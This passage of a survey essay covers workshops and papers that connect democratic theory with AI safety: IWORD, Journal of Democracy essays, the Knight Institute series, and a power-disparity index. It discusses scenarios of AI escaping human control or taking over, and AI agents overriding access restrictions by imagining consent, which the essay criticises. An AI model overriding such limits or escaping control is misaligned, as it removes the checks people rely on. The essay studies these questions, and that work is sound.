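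*Second Interdisciplinary Workshop on Reimagining Democracy* (Schneier 2024) explains the workshop's unusual format in detail. Up to 48 people attend, and all of them speak. Over two days there are eight panels, each with six ten-minute talks followed by half an hour of questions. Schneier thinks the short talks keep people out of the jargon of their own fields, and that an audience of non-speakers would create a hierarchy. The format is good for finding out what other people work on, but not for testing their work. Each talk gets about five minutes of questions, and an argument like Hadfield-Menell's, whose conclusion depends on its exact assumptions, is hard to examine in that time. Participants also don't have to write anything new, and the organisers encourage them to present their current or favourite research.

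Harvard hosted the first two meetings of the International Workshop on Reimagining Democracy (IWORD). Two Harvard centres funded them, along with the Ford Foundation in 2022 and the Knight Foundation in 2023. Johns Hopkins University hosted the third meeting in Washington, and Yale hosted the fourth in December 2025. The Munk School in Toronto is due to host the next on 8 and 9 December 2026, according to IWORD's *International Workshop on Reimagining Democracy 2026* (2026). Google DeepMind helped fund the Yale meeting, even though the questions in IWORD's *International Workshop on Reimagining Democracy 2025* (2025) included how to democratise private corporations from the inside.

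The workshop was originally about democracy rather than AI. The notes from 2022 record that the shift from talking about government to talking about technology sometimes felt "jarring", and they include the question of why people were discussing AI so much at an event about democracy. By 2024 the special theme was "Democracy and AI", according to IWORD's *International Workshop on Reimagining Democracy 2024* (2024). OpenAI had released ChatGPT a week before the first meeting, which explains the change at least as well as any influence from safety researchers.

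### How many participants worked on AI safety

The published lists of participants allow a rough count of the AI safety researchers who took part. The strict count includes people whose talk, listed employer or earlier career shows that severe risks from advanced AI are a main subject of their work. The looser count adds everyone listed with Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, whatever they do there. The 2024 figures are based on the 43 talks summarised in *Third Interdisciplinary Workshop on Reimagining Democracy (IWORD 2024)* (Schneier, 2025), and the 2025 figures on the 45 names in IWORD's *Attendees*.

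| Meeting | People listed | Strict count | Looser count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, Washington | 43 | 2 (Helen Toner, Richard Ngo) | 5 (also Saffron Huang, Michiel Bakker, MH Tessler) |
| 2025, Yale | 45 | 0 | 3 (Michiel Bakker, Tyna Eloundou, Manon Revel) |

Toner, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, had sat on OpenAI's board, and Ngo had worked at the company. Neither is on the 2025 list.

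Some cases are debatable. Neither count includes Ivan Vendrov, who told the 2024 meeting that nothing human might survive the near future, because he was working at Midjourney, which makes an image generator. Both counts also leave out Divya Siddarth, whose Collective Intelligence Project had worked with Anthropic and with AI safety institutes. The looser count probably includes too many people, since Bakker and Tessler spoke about using AI to help groups deliberate. The 2025 list gives employers but not talks, so the zero for that year is less certain than the two for 2024. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition, which covers bias and privacy, would produce much higher numbers. But safety researchers made up at most 12 percent of the participants in 2024 and 7 percent in 2025 under the definitions most of them use.

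### What the participants discussed

The clearest exchange came in December 2023, a month after the Stanford workshop, when Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind gave a talk called "A New Leviathan". He said that AI companies increasingly shape what people know and want, and that their models reflect the principles of whoever made them. He added that those principles come partly from paid raters, who are often unrepresentative of the people the models affect.

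Since people disagree about values, Gabriel looked for a way to choose principles without assuming any one morality. One option was John Rawls's veil of ignorance, which means choosing principles without knowing one's own place in the world. Gabriel associated this with strict safety standards, protection for human autonomy, and a share of AI's material benefits for everyone, with more for the worst off. The other option was to have citizens' assemblies and representative raters choose. He added that legitimacy requires both justification and consent. A philosopher reasoning alone behind a veil of ignorance may find principles that everyone *should* accept, but she has not obtained anyone else's consent to them.

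Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, spoke on the same panel. She proposed that an assembly representing all of humanity should influence how companies are run, criticised Meta's oversight board as technocratic, and questioned its independence. Aviv Ovadya, who works on democratic processes for AI companies, wanted such assemblies to make binding decisions. He warned of "participation washing", or consultation for show, but thought critics should compare these processes with realistic alternatives rather than with an ideal democracy. In the discussion, participants asked who would enforce a global assembly's decisions and whether it would force one system on very different communities. In his notes, Schneier doesn't say who raised these objections or whether any speakers changed their minds.

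A year later, Toner presented the group with an argument about power similar to gradual disempowerment. She said even people who doubt that AGI will arrive this decade should plan for it arriving in ten, twenty or thirty years, because institutions change slowly. She feared that if governments no longer needed people to work, fight or enforce the law, the owners of capital might be able to disregard everyone else.

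Melissa Schwartzberg of New York University had just given the meeting an English example of the same mechanism working in people's favour. The state needed local knowledge, so it extended jury service from knights and landowners to peasants. This led to a wider franchise, as the threshold for voting fell from 100 shillings a year to 40. If she is right, people have gained political standing by supplying information as well as labour and soldiers. A government that could learn what it needed from automated surveillance would then have one less reason to listen to them. Schneier's summaries for 2024 cover only the talks, so it isn't clear whether anyone there connected her example to surveillance. A historian of democracy and a safety researcher could write a good joint paper on it.

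In March 2024 Harvard's Ash Center published twelve essays from the 2023 meeting. The essays, listed in Schneier (2024), *Essays from the Second IWORD*, range from one on voting in jails to a story about a direct democracy in a radioactive region. Each has a single author, and none of the titles mentions catastrophic risk or loss of control, but several essays concern algorithms. Niclas Boehmer wrote about transparency in algorithmic governance, also the subject of his talk. When residents vote on how to spend a town's budget, a simple counting rule is easy to check but can treat minorities unfairly. A proportional rule is fairer, but nobody can work out the result by hand. Boehmer argued that publishing the code doesn't solve this problem, because most residents can't read it and need reasons they can understand.

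Schneier wrote the essay *AI and Lossy Bottlenecks* with Tantum Collins, an AI researcher who had worked at DeepMind and spoke at the 2023 meeting. In the essay, which Schneier reprints in *Entries Tagged "democracy"*, they argue that a ballot captures little of what a voter thinks, and that an AI system could represent a voter's views in far more detail. They also warn about privacy and insist that people must still deliberate. The essay is joint work, but it is about using AI to improve democracy and has little to do with preventing serious harm from AI.

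### Whether a democracy should permit AGI

The Ash Center also published *AGI and Democracy*, by Lazar and Alex Pascal. Pascal had helped to lead the Biden administration's policy on AI and on democracy. The cover is dated March 2023, but this must be a mistake, because Lazar and Pascal write about 2023 as a year that is over, mention that November's crisis on OpenAI's board, and link to a news article of 18 January 2024. The right date is almost certainly March 2024, which appears in the file's address. The header places the essay in the IWORD series, but it isn't among the twelve that Schneier listed on 8 March 2024, so the centre may have added it later.

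Lazar and Pascal define AGI as a computational system that can perform any human cognitive function at least as well as the median person. The companies trying to build it expected to succeed within two to five years. Lazar and Pascal object that the public had been debating "guardrails", taking for granted that somebody would build AGI. They argue that the people are sovereign in a democracy, so they should choose together whether to have a technology that could transform everyone's life. Instead, a few people at a few companies were choosing for them, which Lazar and Pascal call "self-evidently undemocratic". They don't think AGI is inevitable, and point out that societies have held back human cloning.

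Lazar and Pascal argue that even if the public chose AGI, companies couldn't make its development democratic by collecting public input, because whoever asks for the input decides what it can be about. A company might ask people how a chatbot should discuss abortion, for example, but not whether to train the chatbot on their private messages. Because tens of billions of dollars have been invested, Lazar and Pascal expect investors' interests to prevail whenever they conflict with public input. They therefore want deep democratic oversight of private development and a "public option", a well-funded public programme to develop AI.

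Lazar and Pascal's last argument, directed at alignment researchers, is that making AGI controllable isn't enough if nobody ends up controlling it. If AGI were better than most people at all cognitive tasks, it would very probably be better at governing too, so clubs, workplaces and government agencies would have good reason to let it make and enforce their rules. Later they might let it choose which problems to work on, and eventually set society's priorities. Nobody would have seized power, and the system might have done exactly what people asked. Lazar and Pascal don't think human supervision would prevent this, because people who oversee automated systems tend to fail at the critical moment.

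Safety researchers can study this argument by measuring how often supervisors notice errors and intervene. Lazar and Pascal overstate the evidence when they call such supervision "doomed" in every domain. Airline pilots, for example, supervise autopilots with a very good safety record. But pilots train for emergencies and usually know what a safe flight looks like, whereas officials supervising a system that knows more than they do would often have no such standard for judging it.

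The claim that the public must give permission in advance is harder to defend. Democracies usually let people invent things without asking everyone affected, and legislate if problems appear. Lazar and Pascal reverse that order because they think AGI could disrupt society more than any earlier innovation and that the chance to shape it may pass. Someone who expects slower change could share their democratic principles and still prefer the usual approach. The cloning example is also only partly reassuring, because a country that gives up cloning loses little, while one that gives up AGI may fear losing economic and military power to a rival. Lazar and Pascal don't discuss what a democracy should do if an autocracy goes ahead.

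Lazar and Pascal are also vague about which people should decide. At the 2023 workshop, Archon Fung, a political scientist at Harvard, defended the principle that people should be able to influence an organisation if, and only if, its decisions regularly or deeply affect their important interests. If AGI would transform lives everywhere, Fung's principle gives people in Kenya or Brazil a claim to influence an American developer, even though they can't vote in American elections. Lazar and Pascal appeal to democratic publics and to "we the People", but no existing institution could give permission on behalf of everyone affected.

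A majority might also vote to let AGI govern. Lazar and Pascal would oppose this, but say that people should debate it openly. Ulrich Wagrandl, who teaches constitutional law in Vienna, described an older version of the problem at the same workshop. Under "militant democracy", a state bans parties that would use democratic rights to destroy democracy, as Germany has done with Nazi and Communist parties. By analogy, a constitution could forbid handing over certain decisions to AI even if most voters wanted to. Lazar and Pascal's essay doesn't propose this, but their reasons for valuing self-government would support some limit of this kind.

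### Bengio, and Allen and Weyl, in the Journal of Democracy

The *Journal of Democracy* has given safety researchers more space than IWORD has. Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known figures in AI, wrote *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023) for readers who mostly study elections and authoritarian regimes. The October 2023 issue also carried essays by Ovadya and by Tom Davidson, a safety researcher who warned about AI systems that pursue their own objectives (Journal of Democracy, *Will AI End Democracy?*, 2023). Three months later the journal published *The Real Dangers of Generative AI*, by Allen, a political philosopher, and Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research.

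Bengio's main fear is that superhuman AI could arrive within a few years, before anyone can guarantee control of it. But he thinks controlling it would also be dangerous, because the few people in charge would have more power than anyone in history. The Journal of Democracy quotes him calling this "a blatant contradiction with the very principle of democracy". He also warns that governments could use AI to tighten their hold on power. Democracy Digest's *How democracy can defend humanity against AI's catastrophic outcomes* reports that he proposes protecting and, if possible, strengthening democracy and human rights, with decentralised power and checks and balances.

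Bengio also suggested setting up a new body to defend humanity against these dangers, in an interview summarised in The Decoder's *Yoshua Bengio fears catastrophic AI risks, calls for 'defense of humanity' organization*. Such a body could reduce one of his two fears while adding to the other. To stop a rogue AI, it would probably need very capable AI of its own and some secrecy, which would make it a concentration of power itself. Checks and balances would reduce that danger but might also slow the body down in an emergency. Lazar later found the same problem in safety policy generally, and democratic theorists have centuries of experience to offer on it.

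Allen and Weyl describe two dangers that arise together, "collapse" and "singularity". Generative AI makes it possible to deceive people, and to spread information stripped of its context, on a scale that could undermine the foundations of democracy. Meanwhile, the cost of building models and the race to build them favour concentrations of public and private power that are not accountable to any electorate. Allen and Weyl connect the word "singularity" with the concentration of political and economic power, rather than with runaway technical progress as technologists usually do, so loss of control over a machine is not central to their account.

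According to the journal's summary in *Safeguarding Democracy for the AI Era*, avoiding both dangers will require new ways of governing. At IWORD a few weeks earlier, Weyl had described part of what he wants, called "plurality", which means developing technology that helps very different people work together. In the discussion he questioned two common stories about the future, one in which everyone moves into a virtual world and another in which AI takes over and either makes people comfortable or kills them. He thought both stories made the outcome seem inevitable and left out what people could choose to build.

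All three writers therefore oppose centralised control, but for somewhat different reasons. Bengio treats it as a danger that could follow even if researchers solve the control problem. Allen and Weyl consider it one of the two main dangers, and think the scale and pace of commercial development are already producing it. The disagreement matters most for policy. If Bengio is right about rogue AI, a government might have to accept some centralisation by restricting who can build the most capable systems. Someone who shares Allen and Weyl's priorities would want much stronger evidence before accepting this.

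Judging by how the journal presented their essays, Bengio never had this argument with Allen and Weyl in print. Bengio's essay came first, so it could not respond to theirs. Allen and Weyl mention no opponent in their abstract and do not discuss loss of control there, though their title might sound like a rebuke to people who worry about extinction. The journal later placed the two essays next to each other in a collection, with separate summaries and no suggestion of a debate. Even a passing citation of Bengio would hardly make their essay a reply, since a reply has to address the other side's premises.

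Later contributions have not filled the gap. In *AI's Real Dangers For Democracy* (2025), Jackson and Woolley, two scholars of technology and politics, warn that AI could concentrate wealth and power until only the "facade" of democracy remains. This is fairly close to Bengio's second fear, but they derive it from existing political and economic trends, and their abstract does not mention superhuman AI. According to the journal's summary of their essay, the democratic conversation about AI "has hardly begun", which is disappointing two years after Bengio tried to start one in the same journal.

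### The Allen Lab and joint work

Weyl, who collaborated with Allen, drew on her work on a "connected society" for his account of plurality, and her lab at the Ash Center has continued to work on technology. The lab's main statement is *A Roadmap for Governing AI* (2025), in which Allen, Hubbard and five colleagues object to AI governance that is mainly reactive and punitive and that defends the status quo. They propose "power-sharing liberalism", which holds that the purpose of governing technology is to advance human flourishing, and that this requires political stability and economic empowerment. A regulator who followed it would ask who gains power and income from an AI system, as well as whether the system is dangerous.

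A safety researcher could reasonably reply that some policy has to be reactive and punitive, because a company that ignores a dangerous test result needs to face a penalty. The two approaches are compatible, but combining them would take detailed work, and none of the seven authors is an established safety researcher. Rob Reich, a political philosopher at Stanford, commented on the paper when Allen presented it at a workshop, according to the Ash Center's *GETTING-Plurality* session page. The lab has built a lasting partnership with technologists such as Weyl, who design tools for cooperation, but it did not collaborate with the AI safety field on the *Roadmap*.

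IWORD's organisers claim more success, writing that the discussions have "frequently generated new joint research projects". But the same sentence was already in *International Workshop on Reimagining Democracy 2023*, written when there had been only one previous meeting, and they have repeated it every year since without naming any projects. A better sign is that some people have moved between the two communities. Revel, who spoke about online deliberation in 2024 as a Harvard researcher, was at Google DeepMind by the time of the Yale meeting, though nothing shows that the workshop led to her move. Bakker attended both meetings.

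On this evidence, theorists and safety researchers had real exchanges at IWORD, but little came of them afterward, and in the *Journal of Democracy* the two groups published separately. Lazar and Pascal came closest to engaging with safety research in print, because they accepted for the sake of argument that alignment might succeed and asked what would follow. But they were a philosopher and a former official, and had no alignment researcher as a co-author who might have defended the field.

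## The Knight Institute essay series on AI and democratic freedoms

The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which works on free speech through lawsuits and research, made Seth Lazar its senior AI adviser in August 2024 for one academic year. He used the post to commission full papers on how advanced AI could harm or support democratic freedoms. Contributors had to show one another their drafts before publishing. Speakers at IWORD, by contrast, had ten minutes each and did not have to write anything new.

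### How the institute made the series

The Knight Institute's *Call for Abstracts* set a deadline of 20 September 2024. Lazar and Katy Glenn Bass, the institute's research director, selected the abstracts. Authors had to submit a draft by 25 October and were to read the drafts before meeting for a private workshop in New York on 18 and 19 November. They then had until the public symposium on 10 and 11 April 2025 to revise. The institute offered $6,000 per paper, or $114,000 for the 19 it later announced, and paid for travel and hotels. Columbia's engineering school co-sponsored the symposium.

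Lazar presented the series as a contribution to "sociotechnical AI safety", the field he had promoted at Stanford a year earlier. In their call, the organisers welcomed criticism of AI safety research and promised to favour interdisciplinary papers. They wanted authors to look towards the horizon "without becoming obsessed with what lies beyond it", which discouraged papers about distant superintelligence. They also cited Bengio's essay in the *Journal of Democracy* and Allen and Weyl's as evidence for the same threat. The series was a good opportunity to start a debate between Bengio and Allen and Weyl, which the journal had never held.

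The symposium's panels were more critical of technical safety work than the call had been. One panel started from the claim that narrowly technical approaches misdescribe the risks of AI and miss chances to reduce them, according to the Knight Institute's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Freedoms*. Another treated alignment as a free-speech problem. Partly to avoid lawsuits and embarrassment, companies train models to refuse some requests, which limits what people can express with the models' help. The panel's description extends the concern to "jailbreakers", people who trick a model into breaking its rules. Safety researchers would normally record jailbreaks as failures, but a free-speech lawyer might want to protect some of them.

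When the Knight First Amendment Institute appointed Lazar, it expected participants from the national AI safety institutes, but no announced author listed one of those institutes as an employer. Its project page lists 12 essays, fewer than the 19 papers announced. Authors could also publish in journals, and the page may not be complete.

### Who wrote the papers

The Knight Institute's announcement of the 19 papers lists the authors' employers but not their disciplines, so any classification depends on judgements about their other work. Here, political theorists and political scientists are people whose main research is in political philosophy or political science, and safety researchers are people for whom alignment, or severe harm from advanced AI, is a main subject. A team comes from one field if all its members do broadly the same kind of research.

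- Single authors wrote six papers: Joshua Darr, Hoda Heidari, Peter Henderson, Atoosa Kasirzadeh, Spencer Overton and Daniel Susskind. Some of them, such as Henderson, who works on both computer science and law, cross fields on their own.
- Teams from one field wrote five. Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han are both political scientists, and the other four teams work on computing, including Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote "AI as Normal Technology".
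- Teams from several fields wrote the remaining eight.

Only two of the eight mixed teams included both a political theorist and a safety researcher. The clearer case is a Google DeepMind paper on AI mediation. Its eleven authors include Iason Gabriel, a political philosopher, and Anca Dragan, who has led safety and alignment research at the company, but it is about helping groups deliberate rather than preventing harm. The other is a paper on alignment by Lazar, the psychologists Sydney Levine and Joshua Tenenbaum, and the computer scientist Yejin Choi. It counts only if a psychologist who works on alignment is considered a safety researcher. A broader definition would also include a paper that Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who made the argument for inclusion at Stanford, wrote with Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Rakshit Trivedi.

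Four papers had authors employed by OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta, who filled 18 of the 53 places on the author lists. Counting Choi's affiliation with Nvidia would make it five papers. There was good reason to include company researchers, because they know things about their systems that outsiders don't. But five Meta employees wrote the paper on ranking posts in the public sphere without an outside co-author, although Meta's rankings are an obvious target for criticism.

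The open call seems to have mattered less than the invitations. In the call, the institute named twelve confirmed participants, and eleven of them wrote or co-wrote nine of the 19 papers, including the only two that paired a theorist with a safety researcher. The circle of people who attend these meetings is fairly small, and several authors, among them Farrell, Manon Revel and MH Tessler, also took part in IWORD.

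### Lazar and Cuéllar on AI agents

Lazar wrote his other paper, *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience* (2025), with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a legal scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The paper considers agents that can do a wide range of computer tasks at the level of a competent or expert person but still need people to give them work. It excludes agents that choose their own tasks and AI that rapidly advances science. Many scenarios in which people lose control of AI involve one or the other, so the paper leaves out much of what safety researchers study.

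Lazar and Cuéllar ask which features of AI agents make particular harms or benefits more likely, given what is already happening to democracies, rather than trying to predict whether agents will be good or bad for democracy overall. They think widespread predictions that AI-generated fakes would bring democracies down failed because people considered the technology in isolation. They identify four existing strains on democracies that agents could worsen.

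- Inequality and stagnating living standards make voters more willing to gamble on leaders who attack democratic institutions. Agents could displace office workers much as Chinese competition displaced American factory workers.
- People already distrust what they read online. An agent can post a false claim and then defend it with arguments and sources, so people may give up talking to strangers who could be machines.
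- A few companies already set the rules for much of digital life. If people come to do everything online through those companies' agents, the companies will have a say in all of it.
- Elected leaders in several countries have used legal means to disable courts and the press, and autocrats help one another. Agents could search surveillance records for dissenters and then act against them.

In their argument about corporate power, Lazar and Cuéllar say that automating enough American jobs could easily double or triple the combined revenue of Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Meta, which was about $2.06 trillion in 2024. Americans earn more than $12.5 trillion a year in wages and salaries, so the companies would have to collect about a sixth of all American wages to double their revenue, and a third to triple it. Later in the essay, Lazar and Cuéllar argue that many firms can build leading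 models and that the price of running them is falling quickly, perhaps towards zero. This is hard to reconcile with the revenue forecast, because if competition makes agents very cheap, most of the savings will go to the businesses that use them, and the companies that build them will collect much less. The forecast therefore depends on the market consolidating, which Lazar and Cuéllar do expect unless governments intervene.

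Lazar and Cuéllar also describe three threats they consider comparatively new. The most original involves AI companions. Advertisers and propagandists have mostly failed to change people's minds because they talk *at* them, whereas people are more easily influenced by someone they trust and want to please. Winning that trust used to take a person months for each target, but a companion could do it for millions of people at very little cost. For example, a billionaire might buy the company behind a chatbot that users already consider a friend and quietly change what it tells them about taxes. Lazar and Cuéllar had some evidence that people become attached to companions, but acknowledged that nobody yet knew how well such manipulation would work.

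Cyberattacks are another of these threats, because a society can't govern itself if its infrastructure has collapsed. The last is the growth of executive power. A crisis involving agents, such as a state losing control of one it built as a weapon, could give a leader an excuse to suspend civil liberties. Agents could also replace the civil servants and soldiers who sometimes refuse an order or carry it out slowly.

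This point about obedience is difficult for alignment research, because the better an agent follows its principal's intentions, the more useful it is to an autocrat. Lazar and Cuéllar mention that developers could give agents a conscience and grounds to refuse, but note that this has its own risks. An agent that refuses unlawful orders will sometimes refuse lawful ones by mistake, and somebody has to decide in advance what counts as unlawful. They don't pursue the problem, though it would have been a natural one to work on with a safety researcher.

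As remedies, Lazar and Cuéllar propose agents that work for citizens. "Cognitive prosthetics" would help people act on their considered goals, for instance by choosing their news according to their own interests rather than a platform's. "Shields" would guard against surveillance, cyberattacks and manipulative companions. "Advocates" would speak up for people or associations, such as someone facing a lawsuit meant to silence them. The obvious weakness is that a shield that watches all of a user's conversations has the same access as a companion. Whoever bought the company that makes it could turn it against the user in the way Lazar and Cuéllar fear.

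Lazar and Cuéllar also set limits on delegation. They argue that agents may help people take part in politics, set an agenda and reach decisions, but shouldn't do these things for them. If a government consulted software meant to represent a minority, the minority itself would still be absent. And people who lose a vote have reason to accept the result only if they can see how it came about, which they can't do if a neural network made the decision. These are also objections to the more ambitious proposals at IWORD for representing every voter's views by machine. Lazar and Cuéllar consider it more urgent to repair courts, parliaments and public media than to build any of the agents they propose.

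The institute had announced the essay as "AI Agents Against Democracy?". The new title suits the published text better, because about a third of the argument concerns what agents could do for democracy and "resilience" emphasizes the condition of institutions. But a new title is weak evidence that the workshop changed the argument. The footnotes are more informative. In one, Lazar and Cuéllar credit the legal scholar Aziz Huq when they answer the objection that cyberattacks threaten effective government of any kind, not democracy in particular. They call the point fair and reply that a people needs working institutions to carry out its decisions. So the text does reflect an exchange, but with a legal scholar rather than an AI safety researcher.

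### From disempowerment to a power index

Heidari, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, was to write "A Proposal for an AI Disparity Index: From Harms to Disempowerment". By September 2025 it had become *The AI Power Disparity Index*, a paper with five authors. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2025) propose regularly measuring the power that technology companies, governments, universities and civil society have over one another. They hope to change the debate about AI as the Human Development Index changed economic policy, by getting people to look at more than output.

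Kim and colleagues treat power as a relation between two actors, *A* and *B*, following the political scientist Robert Dahl. They describe it with a list of six components:

(bases, means, scope, degree, cost to *A*, cost to *B*)

Bases are the resources *A* could use, such as money or data, and means are the ways *A* uses them, such as passing a law. Scope covers the parts of *B*'s behaviour that *A* can affect. Degree is how much *A* changes the probability that *B* will act in a certain way. If a company has a 10 percent chance of testing its model without a law and a 90 percent chance with it, the degree is 0.8.

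Kim and colleagues say the list can be used to compare actors on each component or on a single total, but they set no weights and have no data. The invented scores below, out of 10, show how much the weights would matter. A higher score means more power, so a high score on cost means the actor can exert influence at low cost.

| Component | Company over government | Government over company |
|---|---|---|
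| Bases | 9 | 5 |
| Means | 6 | 9 |
| Scope | 4 | 6 |
| Degree | 3 | 8 |
| Cheapness for the actor using power | 7 | 3 |
| Cost to the other of refusing | 4 | 8 |
| Average with equal weights | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| Average with half the weight on bases | 6.9 | 5.9 |

With equal weights, the government has more power over the company than the company has over the government. If resources get half the weight, the company has more. Kim and colleagues warn that some components may not be comparable at all, in which case neither average means much.

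They want experts to settle such questions using the Delphi method, in which participants answer questions anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, and answer again until the results are stable. Anonymity should stop company experts from dominating the discussion. But these experts would still help choose how to measure their own employers' power, and they would have an interest in a measure that makes it look small.

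The experts will also have to resolve an ambiguity in the last component. Kim and colleagues describe it in their text as the cost to *B* of complying, but in their diagram as the cost of refusing. These usually have opposite effects. A regulator has power over a company that would lose its licence by refusing an order, but a company that would go bankrupt by complying has a strong reason to resist.

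Kim and colleagues conclude that the technology sector is gaining power over everyone else, citing recent growth in private investment, cheaper hardware and the wide availability of capable models. The conclusion may well be right, but these trends don't establish it. All of them are changes in resources, and Kim and colleagues warn against reducing power to resources. Cheaper hardware and widely available models could also spread power by letting universities and small firms do more.

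A more serious limitation for safety researchers is that the index covers only power among people and their organisations. In gradual disempowerment, everyone could lose influence together, so the gap between companies and governments might stay the same or even shrink while both lost control. The index as designed would not detect this. The announced title included the word "disempowerment", but the published title does not.

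### Approximating an agreement

Contractualists hold that principles are justified if the people affected would agree to them under suitable conditions. Real negotiation is far too slow for an AI system that makes thousands of decisions an hour. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, propose that the system estimate the result of the negotiation, using only as much effort as the case warrants.

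The system can save effort in two ways. It can simplify the process, by simulating a negotiation or reusing an earlier result, or it can simplify the subject, by settling a whole class of cases at once. Together these give a grid of methods, with the most demanding at the top left and the least demanding at the bottom right.

| What the agreement covers | People negotiate | The system simulates them | The system reuses a result |
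|---|---|---|---|
| One case | A citizens' assembly on a single question | Model each person's interests and find what they would accept | Follow the closest precedent |
| How much each person's welfare counts | A health body sets priorities | Infer how much weight a decision would seem to give each person | Apply stored weights |
| A rule for similar cases | A legislature passes a law | Ask what would happen if everyone followed the rule | Apply a stored rule |

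To choose a method *m*, the system maximises the expected value of

Δ*u*₁ × Δ*u*₂ × … × Δ*u*_N − *C*

where Δ*u*ᵢ is how much person *i* gains from the resulting arrangement, compared with no cooperation, and *C* is the cost of using the method. The product of gains comes from the mathematician John Nash's theory of bargaining. If anyone gains nothing, the product is zero, so the system can't make up for ignoring one person by giving more to the others. In the Stanford example, this would have protected Cal, provided that somebody had put him on the list.

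Levine and colleagues discuss a town that bans noise after 10 p.m. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that applying the ban gives a party host and her neighbour a gain of 2 each, for a product of 4, and takes no effort to work out. On New Year's Eve, a simulated negotiation shows that the neighbour would accept noise until 1 a.m. in return for an invitation, with gains of 4 and 3. The product is 12, and subtracting 3 for the effort of the simulation leaves 9. This is more than the ban's 4, so the simulation is worth running. On an ordinary Tuesday, the best bargain might give gains of 2 and 2.5, for a product of 5. Subtracting 3 leaves 2, so the system should just apply the ban.

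The formula has a technical problem that Levine and colleagues don't discuss. Welfare gains have no natural unit. This doesn't matter in Nash's solution, because rescaling a person's gains leaves the best arrangement unchanged, but it matters once the formula subtracts an amount for computation. Doubling the scale used to measure gains changes the Tuesday products to 16 for the ban and 20 for the bargain. Subtracting 3 from the bargain's product for computation leaves 17, so the bargain now wins, though nothing about the neighbours has changed. Someone therefore has to decide how much computation a unit of welfare is worth. Levine and colleagues offer the formula as only one way to express their idea, and a later version could fix this.

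They also tested whether language models can choose between methods. They wrote 240 cases that an AI agent might face, such as whether to open a protected file belonging to a collaborator who can't be reached. In the easy half, following the usual rule was right. In the hard half, breaking it would benefit everyone, including the person it protected. They prompted four models to answer directly, apply rules, simulate a negotiation, or first decide which method the case called for.

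Applying rules used little computation but often failed on the hard cases. Simulating a negotiation was nearly always right but used the most computation. Models that first chose a method fell in between, and the smallest model benefited most from the prompt. However, Levine and colleagues wrote the correct answers themselves, based on what a simulated negotiation would support, so the high score for simulation shows that the models can reproduce the researchers' reasoning, not that real collaborators would have agreed to let an agent open their files.

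The file case also shows why a safety researcher might resist the proposal. An access restriction is useful because it applies regardless of what an agent believes the owner wants. An agent that may override it after imagining the owner's consent could convince itself that many violations are acceptable, especially if someone were trying to deceive it. One could let agents reason this way about minor courtesies but not about access to files, money or weapons. That would keep some of the flexibility, but agents would have to follow certain rules even when breaking them would seem to benefit everyone.

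Democratic theorists also object, as Gabriel had at IWORD in 2023, that legitimacy requires consent as well as justification. In Levine and colleagues' New Year's Eve case, all the neighbours have agreed to the party, so the system only has to find this out, but in the file case nobody has agreed to anything. Levine and colleagues say that some decisions need real negotiation and that systems could take rules from democratic processes. But whoever designs the system still decides when to simulate a negotiation instead of holding one.

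### Catastrophic risk and later joint work

Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon, dealt most directly with catastrophic risk from AI. The institute announced her paper as "Sociotechnical Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance", the only one of the 19 titles to mention catastrophic risk. Lazar and Cuéllar touch on catastrophe only as something a leader might exploit. It is disappointing that a series on sociotechnical AI safety had only one paper on the subject most safety researchers care about most, and that Kasirzadeh had no collaborator from the technical side of the field.

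The power index is the best example of a collaboration that grew out of the series. Ranjit Singh of the research organisation Data & Society had co-written a different paper, on public participation in testing AI, and joined Heidari's project along with Lazar. In the version the institute published, Kim and colleagues acknowledge its funding and thank participants in its events for feedback. The paper then appeared at a conference on AI ethics in October 2025. The index is so far only a design, and the data still have to be collected, although the MINT Lab describes it on its website as an empirical tool.

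Work on contractualism also continued, although the basic theory didn't come from the series. Levine, Chater and Tenenbaum (2024) had already proposed it as an account of human moral thinking in *Resource-rational contractualism*, three weeks before the private workshop. The series supported its application to AI. The paper on that application was announced with four authors and ended up with twelve, including Gabriel and others at Google DeepMind, and its code is in the MINT Lab's online repository. In June 2026 two of the twelve, Gabriel and Franklin, published a comment on the original theory. *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?* suggests basing the theory on impartial deliberation, which would address the worry that people with poor alternatives do badly in any bargain. Levine, Chater and colleagues replied to the commentaries in *Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational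 contractualism* and used them to revise the theory. This was a real exchange, but between people who were already working together.

Lazar and Cuéllar's partnership began before the series, as Lazar had been a non-resident scholar at Cuéllar's organisation since January 2024. It seems to have ended with publication, since the lab lists no later paper by the two. "AI as Normal Technology", which had no theorist as a co-author, led to a debate with safety researchers. For most of the other papers, including Kasirzadeh's, the institute's record gives only authors and titles, which is too little to tell whether anyone built on them together.

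The phrase "normative competence" appears both in the series and elsewhere. Trivedi, Hadfield and Hadfield-Menell announced a paper on it, with a title that links it to predicting sanctions, or what a community will punish. The MINT Lab's project of the same name is about responding to reasons. A system could have the first ability without the second. In a town that punishes people for sheltering refugees, for example, it could predict the punishment perfectly and still miss the reasons for sheltering them.

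## "AI as Normal Technology" and the reply from the authors of AI 2027

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will change society gradually, as electricity and the internet did. Both are computer scientists at Princeton, and much of their essay is about how technologies spread. But they wrote it for the Knight Institute's series on democratic freedoms, and their policy argument is about power. They think that if governments restrict access to AI for fear of superintelligence, a few companies and the governments themselves will end up with more control.

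Two weeks earlier, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, had published *AI 2027*. It is a scenario in which companies automate AI research, reach AGI by 2027 and, in one ending, lose control to their AI systems by 2030. The timing was a coincidence, but readers soon treated *AI 2027* and "AI as Normal Technology" as opposites. Within seven months their authors had criticised each other in writing, debated several times and published a joint statement.

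### From a new capability to its effects

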